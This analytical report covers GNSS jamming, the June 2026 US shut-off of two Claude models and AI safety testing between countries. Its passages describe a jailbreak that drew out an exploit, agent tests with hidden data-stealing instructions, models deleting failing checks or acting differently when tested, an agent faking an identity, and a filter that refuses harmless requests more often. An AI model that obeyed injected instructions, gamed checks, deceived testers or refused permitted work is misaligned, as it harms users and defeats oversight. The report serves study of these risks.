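National rules sometimes hindered the cooperation that diplomats were promoting. RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, called the EU's long wait for American approval of Galileo's signals "quite the snub" to allies. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American radio use, granted a waiver in November 2018, more than 14 years after the EU and the United States had agreed on a common civilian signal. The waiver covered only some of Galileo's signals and did not extend to GLONASS or BeiDou.

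The delay made little difference to people whose phones already used the foreign signals, since a regulator can't easily detect a device that only receives signals. The rule probably mattered more to companies that need official approval for their equipment, such as makers of aircraft instruments.

Ground stations abroad, however, need the host government's permission. Russia wanted to put GLONASS monitoring stations in the United States, which would have helped it measure its satellites' orbits and clocks. In December 2013 Congress barred such stations unless senior defence and intelligence officials certified that they were safe. The following May, with relations already bad over Crimea, the Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Rogozin threatened to suspend 11 stations in Russia that recorded GPS signals for scientific use.

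The threat did not interrupt GPS for people in Russia, since the satellites don't need those stations to broadcast. Russian phones could still use GPS, and American phones GLONASS, while the two governments argued about the stations. Japan, an American ally, has had no such dispute over its monitoring stations on American soil, which the U.S. Department of State still lists.

### One jammer, several systems

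Civilian signals remain very easy to jam despite all this cooperation. The power that a simple transmitter delivers to a distant receiver is P × (λ/4πd)², where P is the transmitter's power, λ the wavelength and d the distance. GPS's main civilian frequency has a wavelength of about 0.19 metres, so a one-watt jammer 10 kilometres away, with a clear line of sight, delivers about 2.3 × 10⁻¹² watts. That is about 16,000 times the power of the GPS signal, which arrives at about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

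GPS, Galileo and BeiDou share a frequency, which makes a combined receiver cheap but also lets one jammer block all three. Receiving several systems therefore gives less protection against jamming than it might seem. Receivers that use more than one band are harder to jam, but a larger transmitter can jam the other bands too.

Spoofing requires other defences. Galileo now sends data that let a receiver check whether a navigation message came from Galileo. EUSPA reports that manufacturers are starting to add this check, along with multiple antennas and other sensors. The check can expose forged data, but it can't recover a jammed signal.

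At its conference in April 2026, the international federation of airline pilots, IFALPA (2026), reported that interference, including deliberate jamming and spoofing, was becoming more frequent and spreading to more places. The interference had forced aircraft to divert and led to temporary airspace closures. Pilots have an interest in drawing attention to the danger, but the UN agencies had described the same trend a year earlier.

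International bodies have responded mainly with appeals. The International Maritime Organization issued a circular in 2021, ICAO's assembly passed a resolution in 2022, and an ITU conference adopted another in 2023. On 18 March 2025 the heads of all three agencies signed a joint statement expressing "grave concern", which ITU announced a week later in *Protect satellite navigation from interference, UN agencies urge* (2025). It was their first joint statement on the subject, according to Goward (2025) in *UN agencies denounce GNSS interference*. They asked states to protect navigation frequencies from harmful transmissions, as Spatial Source's *UN agencies call for GNSS interference protection* reported. In a text reprinted in RNT Foundation's *ICAO*, ICAO says that nobody expects to solve the problem fully in the short term, so it and the industry are concentrating on limiting the damage.

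The satellite operators' committee has gone no further. It created a task force on interference in 2013 to develop a common format for reports, regular contact between national centres, and guidelines for monitoring networks. A dozen workshops followed, but ICG's *GNSS Monitoring* (2025) noted that some governments still had no system for collecting reports of jamming. The committee's October 2025 recommendation "encourages" states to consider using monitoring to warn users when signals may be blocked or false. The committee didn't ask anyone to stop jamming, and the accompanying text describes the aim as a balance between civilian safety and "national security interests".

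An American and a Russian co-chair the working group that drafted this recommendation. In the same month, after complaints from states around the Baltic, ICAO's assembly condemned Russia for interfering with satellite navigation. It also condemned North Korea for doing so. Naming the states responsible went further than the general appeals, but ICAO can't make either state comply.

The binding radio rules have the same gap for military use. The ITU's ban on harmful interference covers all stations, "whatever their purpose", but another article of the ITU constitution leaves states entirely free in their use of military radio equipment, and they are expected to prevent interference only "so far as possible". The agreement between the United States and Europe also exempts areas of military operations. Governments wrote these exceptions to keep the option of jamming.

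Russia can therefore help set standards for civilian signals while jamming those signals near its borders, without receivers elsewhere dropping GLONASS. A phone in Brazil keeps using GLONASS whatever Russian transmitters do over the Baltic. Making the satellite systems interoperable doesn't restrain how states use them or when they deny them to others.

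## The June 2026 shut-off of Claude models and the push for sovereign AI

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for everyone, Americans included, and began restoring general access to Fable on 1 July. Governments had long feared that Washington would cut off their access to GPS in a similar way. The shut-off is well documented, unlike the stories about the Taiwan Strait and Kargil, but it is less clear what it reveals about American intentions or what other governments could do about it.

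### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. They share the same underlying system, but Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of partners to help them defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

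The department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. A GPS satellite can't detect who is using its signal, while an AI company sees every request but usually doesn't know the user's nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a French engineer in San Francisco and cut off an American in Paris. Many people also reach Claude through another company's cloud service or product, so Anthropic may not know who they are. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order was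 already in force, so it suspended both models for all users.

The order applied to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that the rule covers the use of a chatbot. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. It could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the letter also cited a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia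 and China, yet applied it to the whole world.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked for the order's legal and factual basis. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they also asked whether other public models had the same capability. Anthropic says they did. In its tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks.

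The department began easing its restrictions on 26 June, when it allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* notes that the exemption also covered the organisations' foreign employees, so nobody had to check each employee's nationality.

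On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in exchange to search for and fix security problems, tell the government when it detected malicious use, and help write standards for later models. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but refuses harmless requests more often than before.

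### Allies ask for guarantees

The practical loss was smaller than the reaction suggested. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors all stayed available. Few British hospitals or financial firms can have come to depend on Fable in three days, though The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* described them as losing a tool they had built into their work. Mythos might have been a greater loss, but no European bank had access to it.

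Politicians were more worried about future shut-offs. Nolan (2026) collected reactions from several countries in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, called AI capability "the central question" for national security and defence. Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned President Trump's decision "to restrict European access" in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), although the order hadn't singled out Europe.

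Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer. According to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), he said that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation" but that it would be wrong not to learn from it and diversify.

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, and President Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, Newsday (2026) reported. Delegates also discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said these could be countries or companies, which suggests the idea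 was at an early stage. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination and asked officials to study the effects of frontier AI on financial stability and jobs.

The EU had its best chance to bargain a week later, on 25 June, when it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and AI (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Fable was still offline. France had held out until it received informal assurances that members wouldn't have to copy American export controls on chips. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, and his main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models. He didn't get even an informal promise, according to Reiners's *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s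 “Kill Switch” Fears* (2026). Under a separate trade agreement, the EU is meant to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips (Euronews, 2026), but it got no guarantee that Washington would keep allowing their export.

### A kill switch or a hasty decision?

Many Europeans took the order as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" for AI and is prepared to use it. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

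Reiners, writing for the think tank CEPA in October, thinks these fears are overblown. He argues that officials reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak and used export controls because they had no other tool available. He adds that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it had less self-destructive ways to do it than ordering a very profitable American company to shut off its services.

The evidence mostly supports Reiners on the motive. The order also cut off American users, isn't known to have come with any demand on allied governments, and lasted less than three weeks. It hardly affected China, where Anthropic didn't sell Claude. But a hasty decision isn't very reassuring to a government that depends on the service. An ally facing deliberate coercion could at least accept or refuse a demand, but it can't bargain with officials who aren't thinking about it. Kessler confirmed that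 this kind of letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, so the officials who deal with allies had no formal say.

The US government also still has the power it used in June. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau can limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate with the government before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Reiners wants Washington to guarantee Europeans access. Any such guarantee would probably have an exception for national security, as the 2004 agreement on Galileo did, and national security was the reason for the June order.

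### What other governments are building

The EU had announced its European Technological Sovereignty Package nine days before the shut-off. The package aims for an estimated 422 billion euros of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, and it would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission hasn't confirmed where the money will come from. According to Nolan, only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty, and the rest would be open to all suppliers.

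The French company Mistral is the EU's best hope for a frontier model. In June it was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion, which would pay for less than three months of the single computing cluster that Anthropic rents from its competitor xAI for $1.25 billion a month. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, as saying that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years.

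Britain has a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers but no frontier model. Its strength is testing other countries' models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). New Statesman (2026) described a scenario in which Washington sorts its allies into tiers and Britain's membership in the Five Eyes intelligence group puts it in the top tier. In June, however, Britain lost access along with everyone else.

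Outside Europe, governments usually build a domestic model or data centre on someone else's technology:

- India budgeted a little over $1 billion for its national AI mission in 2024, partly to give researchers and start-ups subsidised access to chips, most of them American.
- South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to compete to build a national model, and Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 processors. In January 2026 the government dropped the entry from Naver, the country's best-known internet company, because it contained a component from Qwen, the model family of China's Alibaba.
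- The United Arab Emirates is building an enormous data-centre campus with OpenAI and other American companies. K2 Think, a reasoning model released by a university in Abu Dhabi in 2025, started from a version of Qwen.
- Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, also relies on Nvidia chips, which it can import only with American approval.

Qwen is useful because it's an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights and run it on their own hardware. No government can withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Reiners says that Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi are much cheaper to run than American ones of comparable performance. A ministry that had downloaded one of them would still have had a fairly good model on 12 June.

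The weakness of this plan is that a downloaded model soon becomes outdated, and the next one is available only if its developer publishes it. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep publishing their models. A government also needs chips to run the model, and about 90% of the world's AI computing power is in American or Chinese hands.

### Pooling resources

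Some groups want countries to build models jointly. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is developing Project Tapestry, a platform that lets institutions in different countries train a shared model without handing over their data. Each site trains a copy of the same model on local data. The sites then exchange their updated weights, combine them into one improved model and repeat the process. On 1 September 2026, AI Alliance (2026) announced the project's first result, in which four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models in this way. The organisers included BharatGen, an Indian project, and Monash University in Melbourne.

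With this method, every member ends up with a complete copy of the model, so if one partner leaves, the others keep what they have. Joint satellite systems lack this advantage. But exchanging weights doesn't reduce the total computing needed, and members would have to find the chips for a frontier model. This is a serious problem for a project founded on the view, stated in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, that there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance".

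Governments could also pool money and hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposed a partnership to do this, noting that American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion. After the shut-off, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for the EU to share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can preserve some real choice.

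### China, the one near-complete duplicate

China is the only country besides the United States with a substantial domestic industry in every layer of AI, from energy and chips to models and applications. Chinese models are good enough to be the fallback for other countries. The June order also seemed odd because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, remained free to download while the United States kept Fable from its allies. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter asking for an end to the restrictions.

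The duplicate is incomplete mainly because of chips. Huawei makes an alternative to Nvidia's processors, but Chinese companies still want Nvidia's. In 2025 the Trump administration relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, reasoning that a shortage would only help Huawei win the market. So Washington does consider the risk of encouraging a rival supplier, at least when the customer is China.

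China may also depend partly on American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude by systematically querying it. If distillation explains much of their success, China's models would fall further behind whenever American companies kept their best systems private. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributes, and Anthropic, as a competitor, has a reason to emphasise it.

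China is now a second supplier for other governments, somewhat as Galileo gave users outside Europe and America a second satellite signal. This option is awkward for the EU, which officially calls China a "systemic rival" and has been trying to reduce its use of Chinese technology.

### What a third frontier developer would cost

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, had been sceptical of plans for a frontier model outside the United States and China. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the shut-off, Leicht (2026) takes the idea seriously and works out what it would require. He starts by assuming that the best AI systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no ally can rely on the United States for access. If both are true, he argues, a country needs its own frontier system whatever the cost.

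No middle power could afford that alone, so Leicht proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out because they depend too much on American security guarantees. The coalition would fund a company run like an American AI laboratory, at a total cost of roughly $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Leicht's estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
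| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power at the start | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht admits that his numbers could be off by a lot, and some are certainly loose. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives, $5–8 million a year, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. Errors of that size hardly affect the total, more than half of which is for hardware.

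The project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips. The EU already plans to build up to five AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if all five went to this project, they would supply only a sixth of the chips it needs.

The chips would also come from an American company, Nvidia, and Washington could block their export. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition threatens to withhold supplies that American chip production depends on, above all the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the finest circuits. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby Washington for the project. He calls this a highly risky bet. It would leave a laboratory meant to be sovereign dependent on American consent for years, and its early researchers would also need American AI agents.

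Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. If the United States withholds its best models, he argues, a follower can't see what to copy, and a second-best model is of little use anyway. If it doesn't, importing the models is cheaper. This argument leaves out short or partial cut-offs, and the only cut-off so far was both short and partial. A model a few months behind the frontier would have been a good substitute for Fable for those 18 days. But older Claude models and other American models were good substitutes too, so the June shut-off gives little reason to build a national follower.

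Leicht concedes at the end of the essay that "in the real world, none of this will happen". He expects countries to manage their dependence instead, by making access deals, attracting American investment and linking their industries to foreign model providers. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute took a similar view, telling German journalists that Europe couldn't compete with models like Fable and should secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investments and backed by credible trade threats.

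Jacob Helberg, the US official behind Pax Silica, also advises against building everything at home, arguing that it would reproduce existing technology at great expense, according to Decode39's *America’s new tech doctrine is built around allies*. He has an interest in giving this advice, since his government wants allies to buy American. It offers financing support and easier export licences to groups of companies that sell American AI abroad, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026).

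The competition economist Cristina Caffarra thinks managed dependence will only deepen the problem. In October Leicht proposed closer integration between European industry and American AI laboratories, and she replied in Caffarra (2026), *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, that this was a recipe for further capture. She also disputes his premise that frontier models produce most of AI's value. If she is right, a country could do well with smaller models, which Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford also recommends, and wouldn't need a half-trillion-dollar project or a special deal with Washington.

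The dispute depends on how much a country loses by being a few months behind, and how long the United States might cut it off. The June shut-off is weak evidence on both questions because it was brief and covered only two very new models. Leicht's conclusion follows from his assumptions, but the price and the reliance on American chips make his project very unlikely. Every country except the United States and, increasingly, China seems likely to depend on others in some form.

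### Trading access for safety

On 17 June, five days after the order, the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford University held the workshop that led to Stanford FSI's memo on AI sovereignty. Even the shut-off hadn't brought shared catastrophic risks into the sovereignty debate. Washington cited a security risk as its reason for the shut-off, but reactions abroad focused on American control over access. The memo adds that discussion could shift if powerful models spread and caused serious harm across borders, for example by disabling critical infrastructure.

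The workshop also considered a bargain in which the United States would guarantee other countries access to its frontier models in return for commitments on safety and security. Those countries might, for example, agree to guard against theft of the weights, watch for misuse and report incidents. A government that wanted the models enough could accept these conditions even if it wasn't worried about catastrophic risks. That makes the deal attractive, given how little interest in those risks the workshop found.

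Distrust of American promises is one obstacle. Another is that the United States has little reason to bind itself unless the other country has something it wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and many countries have nothing comparable. Those that do may be able to use their leverage only once, because American companies would then look for other suppliers. Many poorer countries also worry more about AI displacing informal workers than about catastrophe, so they could see safety conditions as concessions that a richer state demands. A government that sees them this way might sign the commitments but put little effort into keeping them.

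Some funders hope that safety work could give middle powers leverage. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals offering about $10 million, suggests roles for middle powers that include evaluating AI models independently and helping to verify agreements as neutral parties.

Britain's experience in June isn't encouraging. Its AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, about as much as any foreign government had contributed to the model's safety, but the White House still refused Britain an exemption. Britain hadn't negotiated access in return for that help, however, so a formal bargain might have worked better. The clearest trade of access for safety in 2026 was between Washington and Anthropic, which made security commitments and could then sell its models again. Foreign users also regained access, but their governments had no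 part in the deal and no assurance that it would last.

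## Joint tests and common standards for AI safety

A phone can combine GPS with BeiDou because the two systems send similar signals and both governments publish the details. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be a common way of measuring risk. If Britain tested a model for dangerous abilities and Japan could rely on the result, Japan wouldn't have to repeat the test, and the two governments could discuss what to do about the model instead of arguing over the score. Nine countries and the EU have been working towards this since November 2024. They now agree on much of how to run a test, but not on which results would make a model too dangerous to release. China isn't part of the group.

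### Ten members, without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. It brings together the government bodies that study and test AI in Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In its *Mission Statement* (2024), the network promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

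A year later, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members took "safety" out of the group's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and presents better measurement as a way to build trust so that more people will use AI. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The membership stayed the same and the Network still works on tests for abilities such as hacking, so the new name may matter less than it seems. But it suits governments that want to promote AI, since they can support measuring it without suggesting that it's dangerous.

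The Network hasn't explained why China is absent, but some Chinese experts share its members' interest in comparable safety tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from a group whose leaders include Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Its first priority for joint action is to coordinate safety evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The document isn't a Chinese government position, but it suggests that disagreement among specialists about the value of comparable tests isn't the obstacle.

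The United States has been less active in the Network than its membership suggests. It helped run the first of the Network's three joint exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, doesn't list it among the participants in the second. It wasn't one of the nine members that carried out the third, although one of the tests in that exercise used American software.

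### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They chose easy public tests to compare their methods rather than to learn anything new about the model. The results, published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), showed that testing could quickly diverge even among three friendly teams.

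One test consisted of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. It scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's, even though Singapore and the United States had used the same eight examples. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the differences to their limits on answer length and the ways their programs picked the final number out of the model's text. A model that reasons correctly gets no credit if the limit cuts it off before it gives the answer, or if the program picks out the wrong number. Once the teams had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

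The other comparison was harder to resolve. The model had to answer questions about a passage of text, including some that the passage didn't answer. It scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. This time the difference came from the teams' instructions to the model rather than a mistake. The American team had asked it to reason before answering and had spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. The British score was therefore closer to what the model does with little help, and the American score to what it can do with careful instructions.

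Both are reasonable to measure, but a rule based on the score would have to specify which one. If this had been a test of some dangerous skill, and governments had agreed to block any model that scored above 80, the American institute would have blocked Llama and the other two would have let it through.

### Testing agents in nine languages

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, whose results came out in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results.

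Singapore led the half of the exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This half had 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group the request was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as a request to post a file of tweets when one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not send real money or data anywhere.

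Singapore ran all the main tests on two models identified only as A (larger, closed weights) and B (smaller, open weights). Most of the other members translated the tasks and judged the agents' behaviour in one to three languages each. France also tried a different model, and South Korea varied the model's size and temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is.

Model A behaved acceptably in 46% of cases on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B averaged 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation instead of action, the best results had reached about 99%. The models and tasks were different, so the drop is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

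These percentages also mix safety with skill. An agent passed if it ignored a hidden instruction, even if it had failed to recognise it as an instruction. Being unable to complete a harmless task counted as a failure even if the agent did no harm, and in English this happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks. The Canadian team found that Model B did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. It concluded that the agent was worse in Farsi at using the translated tools that a harmful instruction required, rather than safer. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

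Grading was another source of disagreement. Two further AI models judged every result alongside the human graders and disagreed with them in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, humans counted it as a failure, but AI judges sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished. In Mandarin, though, both AI judges were stricter than the humans. The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other too, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

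Despite its size, the exercise can't show how much two institutes' scores would differ, because one institute ran the main tests and most languages had their own graders. A gap between French and Japanese scores could come from the model, the translation or the graders. Even the shared English results differ between two chapters. Model A's overall pass rate is 57% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's, perhaps because the two teams treated unclassifiable results differently.

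### Ten attempts at every puzzle

Britain led the other half of the exercise, which tested hacking. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They used two more models, E and F, and two public collections of puzzles in which the agent has to break into something and find a hidden string of text. Intercode has 79 puzzles, and Cybench has 40 much harder ones. An agent normally had ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

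The three institutes first ran the same baseline tests to make sure their set-ups matched, then varied different settings. Seah and colleagues pool the results without giving a score for each institute, which is a pity, since this was the best chance to see how well three teams could reproduce each other's work.

The choice of puzzles affected the results far more than anything else tested. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in about two thirds of its Intercode attempts and a tenth of its Cybench attempts. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. Temperature affected only one model. In the detailed analysis, Model E did worse as the temperature rose and Model F hardly changed, but the list of key findings swaps the two models, apparently by mistake, and UK AISI's summary repeats the swap.

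The results also show why testers learn little from a single attempt. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others. A model that solves a puzzle 30% of the time will usually fail on one attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. One institute might report the 30% average and another might report that the model can solve the puzzle, and both would be right. The chance of at least one success is more relevant to a hacker who can keep trying, while the average is more relevant to a company deciding whether to rely on the model at work.

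Some failures had little to do with the models. A keyword search found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts at Intercode and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

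### What has to match

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). Under this guidance, testers should always judge models' answers with the same criteria and graders, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the question. They should hold the instructions constant when comparing how two models respond to them. Finding out the most that each model can do may require different instructions for each, since a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak.

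The guidance calls for testers to record every detail of their setup, because they can't always match all of them. Another institute needs to know the exact version of the model, the temperature, how much reasoning the model was allowed, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it had and how the testers combined them. It also needs to know which company was running the model, because the same model can have noticeably different abilities when run by different providers. A model can also give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness.

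Matching can't solve some other problems. A model may look up the answers online or delete the check it was failing. It may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, and testers can't reliably detect a suspicion the model doesn't express. In the agent exercise, one agent created a false identity, used it in a simulated application for an American social security number, and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly".

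The guidance covers only automated tests of models. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, the interpretation of results, and tests of agents, which the Network plans to take up next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The last omission is the most important for safety coordination. Ten institutes could follow the guidance perfectly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release. The Commerce Department and Anthropic had a similar disagreement over Fable in June 2026.

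### Thresholds for help with biological weapons

Unlike the Network, some written standards and company policies specify what a developer should do about a dangerous result. Standards and policies can be compared by how they address a single risk, that a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are rules the companies set for themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. China's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written by the Shanghai AI Laboratory (a research institute) and Concordia AI (a consultancy), isn't law either. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI in any kind of organisation. The table describes the 2025 versions of the first four and the 2023 version of the ISO/IEC standard.

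| Document | When the risk becomes serious | What the developer should then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat | Put safeguards in place before release |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon | Restrict harmful uses and protect the weights better |
| EU code | The company defines its own levels of risk | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable |
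| Chinese framework | The model crosses a "yellow line" (early warning) or a "red line" (intolerable) | Yellow: add protections and control release. Red: suspend development or release |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No threshold | Run a documented process for managing risk |

The American companies' thresholds are similar, but "meaningful" and "significant" help are matters of judgement. The most direct way to measure such help is to give people a task, let some of them use the model, and see how much better they do than the rest. The Network's guidance leaves out this kind of study. The EU code lets companies choose the levels but is stricter about the evidence. According to the guidance, it requires evaluations to be reproducible, and to show that the test is sound and that its results hold in real conditions. The ISO/IEC standard is useful for checking that a company has a process, but a government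 can't use it to determine whether a particular model is dangerous.

A shared test also doesn't oblige anyone to stop. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the leading companies with firm commitments to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. But each company watches for its own triggers and decides on its own response, so none knows what the others would do if a dangerous ability appeared. Mengesha also notes a provision that lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. A company has reason to want this, since holding back achieves less if a rival releases the same ability anyway, but the least careful developer could then set the standard for everyone.

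Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and governments would file plans in advance for what they would do in a given scenario. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act. The proposal draws partly on experiments in which people could prevent a shared disaster by each contributing money. When they didn't know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Vague thresholds could have the same effect on AI developers.

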